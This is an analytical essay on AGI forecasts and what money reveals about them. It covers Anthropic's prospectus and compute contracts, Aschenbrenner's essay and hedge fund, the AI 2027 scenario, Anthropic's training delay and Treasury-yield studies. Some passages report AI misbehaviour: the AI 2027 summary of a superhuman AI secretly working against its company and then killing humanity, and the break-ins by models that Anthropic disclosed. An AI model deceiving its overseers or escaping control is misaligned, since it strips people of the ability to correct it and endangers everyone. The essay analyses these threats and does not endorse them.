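| Slowing down | Company essay: the whole industry should pause | Mowshowitz's reading: only if the rest of the industry does too |

Clark's forecast comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic kept the subjects of these forecasts but replaced most of the probabilities and dates with "could" and "may". Its position on slowing down changed least, although at the end of November it announced a short delay to its own next training run. The passage about accelerating research is less cautious than the rest. Its word "imminently" implies an earlier date than most of Anthropic's leaders have given publicly, though it refers to faster research, not to AI that trains its successor unaided. Anthropic also kept the promise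 of enormous benefits. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) had paired that promise with a warning that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. Amodei also rejected the belief that doom is inevitable, calling it false and self-fulfilling.

As it prepared to sell shares, Anthropic had both legal and commercial reasons to soften its wording. A company that prints a 20% chance of extinction has to be ready to defend the number in court. But Amodei had also become more guarded where no prospectus was involved. According to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), a critic's blog post, he changed the subject when a television interviewer asked him in September whether he believed AI could kill all humans, and later said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

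### What the contracts and the warnings reveal

The warning about existential risk in Anthropic's prospectus is weak evidence of what the company believes. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic once had little to lose by discussing the subject, because doing so marked it out as the careful company, and that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for its statements there. This is only partly right, because the law punishes a company for leaving out a serious risk but rarely for warning too much. A company that thought extinction impossible would lose little by mentioning it, and Anthropic would have taken a large legal risk by staying silent after its chief executive had publicly given odds of 10% to 25%. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic even warned that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation".

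Liability makes the factual disclosures more credible. Whether the break-ins by its models happened is a matter of fact, and so is whether Anthropic had internal estimates to support the word "imminently". Anthropic may be wrong about how fast its research will go, but if it had no such estimates, lawyers for disappointed shareholders could find that out. The passage is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic expects than Clark's 60%, which nobody could sue over.

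The compute contracts are stronger evidence of what Anthropic expects, because they commit it to spending money. Just under half of the $895.4 billion is due by the end of 2030, which is about $105 billion a year, while revenue at the third-quarter rate is $68 billion a year. Some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, although customers can cut their own use quickly. Missing certain payments could also put Anthropic in default on other agreements. Anthropic has underestimated its need for compute before, and warns that it could now overestimate it.

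If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would collect about $288 billion by the end of 2030. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September. The offering added about $92 billion, bringing the total to roughly $526 billion. Contracts would take up to $448 billion of that, leaving as little as $78 billion for salaries, marketing and everything else for more than four years. The other half of the commitments would still be due. Anthropic could probably survive a few years without growth, but much of its new shareholders' money would go to its suppliers.

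The contracts would therefore hurt a company that did not expect strong growth, which makes them a costly signal. They are weaker evidence of what the founders personally expect, because outside shareholders would bear part of any loss. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share with no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), while a trust with no financial stake chooses most of the board.

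The contracts do not require a belief in AGI either. Long-term compute is cheaper than the short-term compute that helped push Anthropic into a loss, so a company that only expected its present products to keep selling well would also sign such contracts. Anthropic's research spending is better evidence of what the company expects. Garfinkle reports that Anthropic used about $9.7 billion of compute to develop models in the first half of 2026, equal to 60% of its revenue. It spent part of that to keep up with competitors, but a company that expected progress to stop would have had little reason to spend so much.

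### What the buyers were paying for

In 2019 OpenAI had almost no sales, so investors could judge it only by its forecast and its researchers. By the time of its 2026 prospectus, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 of them had spent over $10 million. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning established customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Some may have bought because they feared being left behind by AI, but they were paying for a product they could already use.

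Investors who expected a successful software company and investors who were gambling on AGI could both have paid $83 a share. Suppose that Anthropic eventually keeps 30% of its revenue as profit and that investors value the company at 25 times its annual profit. A value of $1.5 trillion then requires $60 billion in profit and $200 billion in revenue, about three times the third-quarter rate. Revenue had more than tripled in the previous two quarters. Now suppose instead that Anthropic would be worthless without AGI and worth $30.9 trillion with it, the value that one calculation gave OpenAI. A 5% chance of AGI would then justify the same price.

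Slower growth matters more to the first group. Revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and by $5.4 billion in the third, so growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. If competition keeps pushing prices down, customers could gain a great deal from AI while shareholders earn little, as happened with optical fibre.

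Anthropic's finances have so far looked healthier than the fibre carriers' did. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion of its investors' money. Customers had paid for much of its other spending, as chip buyers did for each generation of chips under Moore's law. That comparison makes Anthropic's finances look somewhat better than they are, because its suppliers had paid for many of the data centres, and the new contracts commit it to buying compute long before it knows who will want it.

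The sales also make Anthropic's funding less dependent on the AGI forecast. A shareholder who expects only better office software helps pay for the same chips and experiments as one who expects AGI. Anthropic can therefore keep trying to build AGI with money from people who do not believe it will succeed.

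## Situational Awareness and AI 2027: forecasts written to influence events

Two researchers who left OpenAI in April 2024 later published two of the most discussed forecasts of AGI. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, accusing him of sharing internal information, though he denied leaking it. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" (June 2024) urged the United States to prepare for AGI and stay ahead of China. Kokotajlo's "AI 2027" (April 2025), written with four others, warned that a race between the two countries could kill everyone. Both men wanted their readers to act, though neither had an AI model to sell.

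### Counting powers of ten

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected AI to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and to be smarter than anyone by the end of the decade. He predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because, he argued, no start-up could handle superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner extended trends measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train the best models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Better algorithms, which got more out of the same chips, added about another half. Together they multiplied "effective" computing power by about ten each year, or 10,000 in four years. He judged that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to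 that of a bright high-school student, and he expected a similar jump by 2027. Part of it would come from turning chatbots into agents that can carry out long tasks. After that, he thought, hundreds of millions of AI systems working as researchers might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year.

The trends in computing power are much easier to check than the comparison with schoolchildren, since a model can beat a professor at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy. The computing trend continues only while companies keep spending more, and Aschenbrenner set out what that would involve.

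| Year | Cost of the largest cluster | Power it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts |
| 2026 | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The last row would require more than a fifth of American electricity production. His AGI forecast therefore included a forecast of investment, and how much people invest depends partly on whether they believe forecasts like his.

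### A fund with the same name

"Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI", Aschenbrenner wrote on his website. If he was right, anyone who believed him could profit by buying shares in the companies that would supply the chips, power and buildings. He had already founded an investment firm when the essay appeared, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

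Early backers of his hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. In *15岁上哥大，24岁握200亿美金*, a Tencent News profile, Hu (2026) reports that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by August 2025 and more than $20 billion nine months later. It bought shares in chip and memory makers, power suppliers and data-centre operators, took a private stake in Anthropic, and bet against software companies that AI might harm. Hu points out that nearly all of this portfolio depended on technology companies spending ever more on compute, although it looked varied.

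In July 2026 these shares fell together. *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026) reports that Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave, four of the largest holdings the fund had disclosed for the end of March, each lost more than 35% during the month. The bets against software companies lost money too. The fund had also borrowed heavily. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) cites reports of leverage as high as 400%. If a fund holds $4 of shares for every $1 its investors put in, a 25% fall in the shares wipes out the investors' money. The banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner had to sell the fund's publicly traded shares at a discount to Citadel, a larger hedge fund, six days after encouraging his investors to put in more money.

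The table combines returns reported by Hu with those in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

| Period | Return after fees |
|---|---|
| Launch to June 2026 | +1,551% |
| January–June 2026 | +439% |
| July–September 2026 | −65% |
| January–September 2026 | +88.5% |

The last three figures are consistent, since 5.39 × 0.35 is about 1.89. By the same arithmetic, $100 invested at the launch had grown to about $1,650 by the end of June, then fallen to about $580 by the end of September. An investment of $100 made at the end of June was worth $35 by the end of September. Estimates of the fund's peak size range from $24 billion to $45 billion, and about $10 billion was left after the sale.

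By the end of September the fund was buying again. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, and much smaller stakes in four other companies. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, though Aschenbrenner may have sold before then. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warns against reading too much into the fund's filings. They leave out bets against companies, most foreign shares, cash and private stakes. The fund's stake in Anthropic alone was worth an estimated $5 billion before the company's listing.

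In November Aschenbrenner described the fund's new approach to risk to his investors: "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never" (BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss* (2026)). The same month, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that he was discussing borrowing again.

### Does a stake make a forecaster more credible?

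Hu reports that Aschenbrenner's supporters valued his willingness to bet on his own judgement. But a bet is credible evidence of a forecaster's confidence only if his own money is at risk, and hedge-fund managers commonly keep about a fifth of any gain and do not refund losses. Suppose a manager puts $1 billion of investors' money on a bet that is equally likely to double it or lose it all. He can expect to earn 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion, or $100 million, and his investors can expect to lose the same amount. A manager paid this way can expect to profit from persuading people to back a bold forecast even if it is no better than a coin toss.

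The essay also advertised the fund. *Das nächste KI-Wunderkind* (Pucker, 2026) describes how investors around the world studied the fund's purchases once it was famous. If they copied those purchases, they would have pushed up the prices of shares the fund already owned, which would have made the essay's forecast look better. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, but it would have done little to bring AGI closer, because most of the money spent on listed shares goes to the previous owner and not to the company.

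The fund's returns are poor evidence for or against AGI. The shares it held would rise if companies kept building data centres, whether or not these produced AGI, and Aschenbrenner could sell them years before anyone knew. The loss in July did not disprove his forecast either. Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that fortunes depend less on being right than on the size, timing and financing of a bet. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 has a strong reason to make sure his fund survives until then, so the borrowing is evidence of great confidence but also of poor judgement about what could happen before then.

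Kokotajlo sent a clearer signal of sincerity when he left OpenAI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His team did have some financial ties, however. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists Jonas Vollmer, who works for a venture-capital firm that invested early in Anthropic, as a member. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Aschenbrenner clearly fails that test now that he is a large shareholder in Anthropic. His stake is evidence that he means what he says, but it also gives readers a reason to check his claims against other people's data.

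### A scenario with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025, but by early 2026 they make the company's research on algorithms 50% faster. China responds by gathering its best researchers and chips in one place, and early in 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's best model. By March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. By September it has one that outperforms the best AI researchers and is secretly working against the company. When this is discovered, a small committee has to decide whether to continue.

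In one ending of AI 2027, the committee carries on, mostly because it fears China, and in 2030 the AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, replaces the AI with one it can trust, and stays ahead of China, but a handful of people end up with enormous power.

The team wrote that they had "no desire to hype AI" but that superintelligence by the end of the decade was "strikingly plausible". They presented the story as a prediction, not a recommendation, and offered prizes for rival scenarios. Kokotajlo had some credibility as a forecaster because, as he and his colleagues point out, he had predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs more than a year before ChatGPT.

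A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If a scenario contains 20 independent developments that are each 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, says the team accepted this drawback because working through the details produces specific hypotheses that people can discuss.

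Lifland also explains that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, and the other authors expected AGI later still, but the team kept 2027 in the title. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and put his estimate at around 2030. In December the team released a new model that forecast the full automation of coding several years later than their original model had, mainly because they now assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. During 2026, as coding agents improved quickly, the authors moved some of their dates earlier.

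### Readers in Washington

JD Vance, the American vice-president, is the best-documented reader of "AI 2027" in government. He told Ross Douthat of The New York Times in May 2025 that he had read it and worried about such things. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI began to get out of control, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause.

This is the same dilemma OpenBrain's committee faces, but Vance may not have got it from the scenario. In February 2025, two months before the scenario was published, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan about winning the race. There is therefore a record of a very senior official reading the warning, but none of him acting differently because of it.

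The evidence for Aschenbrenner's influence is similar. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, publicly recommended "Situational Awareness" in September 2024, though she held no office. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The proposal closely resembled the government project in the essay, but the commission could have found the ideas elsewhere. The United States had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Hu reports that some of Aschenbrenner's former colleagues thought many of his ideas were already common in Silicon Valley. Drafts of the proposal, or testimony from the people who wrote it, would be better evidence than the resemblance.

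### A race that both sides expect

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has long argued that talk of an AI race is itself dangerous. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave warned that it could lead governments to neglect safety and treat one another as enemies even if no race was under way. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) he argued that there was little evidence that China was sprinting towards superintelligence, and that Americans who insisted it was could help to cause such a sprint. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, thought that "AI 2027" made a frightening outcome more likely by making it look unavoidable.

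A simple example shows when this would happen. Suppose that each of two governments values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. A government that thinks the other will race with probability *p* can expect 4(1 − *p*) from holding back and 3(1 − *p*) + *p* from racing, so holding back is better only if *p* is below one half. A forecast that persuades both governments to raise *p* from 40% to 60% would therefore lead both to race, as each had feared, even though both would prefer that neither did.

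If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, however, each government would do better to race whatever it expected the other to do, and the forecast would change nothing except perhaps the date. This is close to Aschenbrenner's position. He thinks superintelligence will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, so any government that understands the technology will want it first. In his view, the United States needs a healthy lead because only a lead would give it time to make AI safe. Much of his disagreement with Ó hÉigeartaigh is about whether China's leaders value superintelligence the same way, which an American essay cannot settle.

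The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind "AI 2027", replies that it opposes the race. It has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume research only if the talks failed and China was determined to race, and then only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

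That answers the charge that the authors wanted a race, but a scenario can have effects its authors did not want. A reader can accept its premise that China will not stop and ignore its warning about what happens next. Still, expecting a race has not ruled out cooperation. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic form of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument.

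### The forecasts in December 2026

Most of the important dates in both texts are still in the future, but a good number of the predictions can already be checked.

| Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: AI outpaces many graduates by 2025/26 | Correct |
| *Situational Awareness*: largest cluster of about 1 gigawatt in 2026 | Correct |
| *Situational Awareness*: about 10 gigawatts in 2028 | Far above current plans for the start of that year |
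| *Situational Awareness*: AGI by 2027 | Open |
| *Situational Awareness*: government AGI project by 2027/28 | Open, with no such project yet |
| *AI 2027*: AI noticeably speeds up AI research in 2026 | Broadly correct |
| *AI 2027*: China gathers its AI effort in one place in mid-2026 | Wrong |
| *AI 2027*: American shares rise 30% in 2026 | Wrong so far, with a rise of under 10% |
| *AI 2027*: superintelligence by the end of 2027 | Open |

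Aschenbrenner's forecast of computing power for 2026 was especially accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*, the largest data centre drew 946 megawatts in June 2026, close to the gigawatt he predicted. The largest planned for the start of 2028 would draw about 1.7 gigawatts, so construction would have to speed up enormously to reach the ten he predicted for that year. He wrote in 2024 that companies' boardroom plans were already growing tenfold every six months, so he was partly reporting what insiders intended to do. The accuracy of his forecast therefore does not show that it caused the building.

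His predictions about China are more disputed. Contributors to *How did Leo do*, an online attempt to grade the essay, disagreed over the race with China and over how well freely available models would keep up.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the progress that the scenario fits into the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would take about 51 months, until the summer of 2029. But progress has since accelerated. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. By late November he thought that AI could not yet build its successor unaided but might be able to soon, so the scenario's dates for 2027 could still be met.

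*AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an assessment from April 2026, found that some problems with controlling AI appeared before the capabilities that were supposed to cause them. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus only partly fit this pattern, because OpenBrain's AI pursues its own goals in the scenario, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were doing so.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

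"AI 2027" was written by people who would be glad if their forecast proved self-defeating. There were signs in 2026 that people inside the AI companies were worried enough to act. In July, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. They warned that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

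Anthropic then slowed down slightly on its own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed laws to limit the speed of AI development and said that the company had already taken steps of its own, including delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the passage. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and security, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

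The AI Futures Project ran the delay through its forecasting model. Lifland reports that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can keep improving its algorithms and working with its existing models. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of the announcement, noted that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow it further.

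Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's ideas, a waiting period before a company may use a new AI model to help build the next one. Anthropic has promised to try 14 days, and Amodei suggests the law should require 60 to 90. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
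|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 126 days to superintelligence |

Researchers lose little during a wait because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and even the 60-day wait is far shorter than that. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

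All these estimates come from one model, built by people who want a much longer pause, and its dates have moved by years since 2025. The small effect of the training delay is more believable than the exact number of days, because most research never stopped. The estimates are also the kind of conditional forecast that Sarma and colleagues recommended, since a government can use them to judge roughly how much time each measure would gain.

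Neither text should be credited with the delay. Amodei dates his work on AI's risks to 2016 and his call to slow down to the acceleration of 2026. He has documented that Anthropic acted on its own forecast of faster progress. He hopes other companies will copy its precautions, as he says they have done when Anthropic's practices helped it recruit. If rivals also delayed their training, the effect would be larger than 2 to 3 days. If they used the six weeks to catch up, Anthropic would lose part of its lead and AGI would arrive at almost the same time.

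## What US Treasury bonds show about investors' beliefs

Anthropic's shareholders and the clients of Aschenbrenner's fund chose to bet on AI, so their enthusiasm reveals little about what other investors expect. Buying US Treasury bonds is not such a bet, because the government promises the same payments however AI companies perform. If news about AI moves the price of these bonds, it has probably changed what investors expect of the economy as a whole, or of the government's finances.

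A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it today and holding it until the government repays it. The yield falls when the price rises. A bond that repays $1,000 in 30 years, with no interest along the way, costs about $412 at a yield of 3% and $424 at 2.9%. That difference in yield, a tenth of a percentage point, is ten basis points. Some Treasury bonds, known as TIPS, pay more when consumer prices rise, so their yields are close to the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation.

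Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, as *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) explains. Faster growth could raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise the interest rate investors use to value those profits today. The company that builds transformative AI might not be listed, or might have promised its profits to a charity. Human extinction would make every share worthless, so hope and fear about AI move share prices in opposite directions, while both raise interest rates.

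### What sets the real interest rate

Someone who saves a dollar gives up consumption now for more later. An extra dollar is worth less to people the richer they are, and economists often assume its value is *C*^(−*γ*), where *C* is a person's consumption and *γ* measures how quickly the value falls as consumption rises. If *γ* is 2, someone whose consumption doubles values an extra dollar a quarter as much.

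People go on saving until a dollar is worth as much to them today as the repayment will be next year:

*C*₀^(−*γ*) = (1 + *r*) × e^(−*ρ*) × e^(−*δ*) × E[*C*₁^(−*γ*)].

A saver who lends at the real rate *r* gets back 1 + *r* dollars. The saver values them less because of impatience (*ρ*) and because of the annual risk *δ* that humanity will not survive to spend them. E stands for the average over everything that might happen to consumption by next year. If the growth rate of consumption follows a bell curve with mean *g* and standard deviation *σ*, the average of (*C*₁/*C*₀)^(−*γ*) is e^(−*γg* + ½*γ*²*σ*²). Dividing both sides by *C*₀^(−*γ*) and taking logarithms then gives

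*r* ≈ *ρ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*σ*² + *δ*.

Expected growth raises interest rates because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. Extinction risk also raises rates, because people have less reason to save money they may not live to spend. Uncertainty lowers rates because people save more when they fear a bad year.

With *γ* = 2, raising expected growth from 2% to 11% a year adds 2 × 9 = 18 percentage points to the real interest rate. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate by 2*σ*², which would cancel that increase only if the standard deviation of growth were an extreme 30 percentage points.

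The formula is a better guide to changes in the rate than to its level. With impatience of 1% and ordinary growth of 2%, it gives a real rate of about 5%, but investors have accepted much less than that for most of this century.

### Low rates as evidence against early AGI

Chow and colleagues first made their argument in a blog post in January 2023. They assumed that *γ* was 1 and impatience was 1%, so a rise in growth from 2% to 30% would lift the real rate from 3% to 31%. But the American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong. They estimated that if investors were wrong, betting on a rise in rates could make at least $1 trillion in the Treasury market alone.

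Chow and colleagues also used forecasters' surveys from up to 89 countries to check whether growth and interest rates are related as the formula implies. When expected growth rose by one point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average, not the two points that *γ* = 2 implies. Based on that average, nine extra points of growth would add about five points to the rate instead of 18. Changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates. They left out cases where expected growth moved by more than half a point between surveys, so their estimate comes from much smaller changes than AGI might bring.

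The evidence on extinction risk is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on schooling after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Young people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in the future when they may not live to see it, but they didn't measure interest rates.

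Halperin still defended the argument in 2026, but with a narrower conclusion. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded on 31 March, he put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. This was the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range, and he attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to the fight against inflation. He thought the rate was too low for investors to strongly expect 10% or 30% growth soon. He doubted that anyone could detect an acceleration to 5% in interest rates, though that would also be remarkable.

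Many things besides expected growth affect the level of interest rates. Rachel (2025), in *What Next for r*?*, estimates that shifts in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the underlying real rate in advanced economies by about 5 percentage points over half a century. Changes that large could easily hide the effect of investors expecting somewhat faster growth.

Long-term yields are also weak evidence of what investors believe about unlikely outcomes, even extreme ones. Suppose investors think there is a chance *p* that, before a bond matures in *T* years, AI either kills everyone or makes people so rich that money no longer matters. The bond is then worth a fraction *p* less today, and spreading that loss over the *T* years adds about −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to its yield.

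| Chance that money stops mattering before the bond matures | Added to 10-year yield | Added to 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Explosive growth has nearly the same effect. After 30 years of growth at 11%, people would be about 23 times as rich, and with *γ* = 2 an extra dollar would be worth about one five-hundredth as much as today.

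If every bond investor agreed with Amodei that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity, and thought this would happen within 30 years if it happened at all, the 30-year yield would be at most one percentage point higher. Believing OpenAI's warning that money might lose its role would also raise the yield by at most one point. Low rates are therefore good evidence that bond investors did not think AGI was probable within ten years, but weak evidence that they dismissed the possibility.

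### Thirty model releases

One way around this problem is to look at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) did this for a small set of model releases. A greatly extended version, dated July 2026, covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. More than half of the dates are in 2025.

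Andrews and Farboodi followed yields from 30 trading days before each model release to 30 trading days after it, about six weeks on either side. They started before the release because outsiders often see a model before the public does. Many of these windows overlap, so they used a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all the releases whose windows include that day.

Long-term yields fell by an average of more than ten basis points at some maturities. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release and lasted about six weeks after it. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot explain the whole decline.

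To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting website Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have predicted when the first general AI system will appear. The median predicted date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around those 17 releases, while the changes around the other 13 were smaller and could have been due to chance.

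Yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often a decline this large would occur by chance. In a permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. This assumes that the timing of releases within a year is effectively random, which may be wrong if one company rushes out a model because a rival has just released one. Their time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the pattern of release dates and shifting the record of yields backwards and forwards by up to 199 trading days, although they had to drop releases after early July 2025 to do this. In a third test, they checked whether yields fell more when the Metaculus date moved closer by a larger amount.

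Each p-value in the table is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI releases and yields were unrelated. Andrews and Farboodi corrected the p-values for testing many maturities at once.

| Releases and test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that brought AI closer, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
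| 17 that brought AI closer, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that pushed AI back, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Size of forecast change against size of yield change | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence is fairly strong over the shorter window and for the releases that brought AI closer. Over the longer window, which includes more unrelated news, most of the results could be chance.

Other events around those dates could have caused the declines. For instance, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and investors rushed into Treasuries. Leaving out any single release made little difference, but leaving out two or three could remove the statistical significance, though yields still fell. The declines at long maturities also persisted when Andrews and Farboodi controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news,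 and when they drew their random dates only from days with other scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports.

These results count against the bet on rising rates that Chow and colleagues described. On average, someone who made that bet because they believed in rapid AI progress would have lost money around the releases that supported their belief.

In 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution summarised the earlier version of the paper in a post titled *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* Its answer was "No", because falling yields seemed to mean lower expected growth. In the new version, Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since AI news would otherwise not affect government bonds. The two answers are compatible, because investors may think that AI will matter a great deal to the economy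 without expecting what the AI companies expect.

### Yields rise when the model is free

The four companies Andrews and Farboodi studied mostly keep their models private and sell access to them. Other developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, have published open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added these developers and compared 23 open releases with 24 closed ones.

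Yields on 30-year Treasuries fell by 13 to 18 basis points around the closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around the open ones, measured from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Corporate bond yields followed much the same pattern, and TIPS yields followed a weaker version of it. When Björkegren pooled all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. He found no consistent difference between strong and weak models, between Chinese and other open models, or between releases that brought the Metaculus date closer and those that pushed it back.

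The rise around open releases is less certain, because in some of Björkegren's tests it was hard to distinguish from the general trend. The gap between open and closed releases held up better. Open and closed models use similar technology, so the gap suggests that bond investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is. Free models might, for example, lead thousands of ordinary firms to borrow and invest, while a closed model mainly enriches its owner. Fear of human extinction seems a less likely explanation, because investors would have to think that a free model from Meta makes extinction more likely and a better one from OpenAI makes it less likely.

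### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Under the formula, good AI news could lower yields if it led investors to expect less growth, feel more uncertain about growth, or see a smaller chance that extinction or abundance will make money irrelevant. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that uncertainty increased. If releases had made long-run growth more uncertain, the interest rates implied for distant years would have fallen more than those for nearer years, but they did not.

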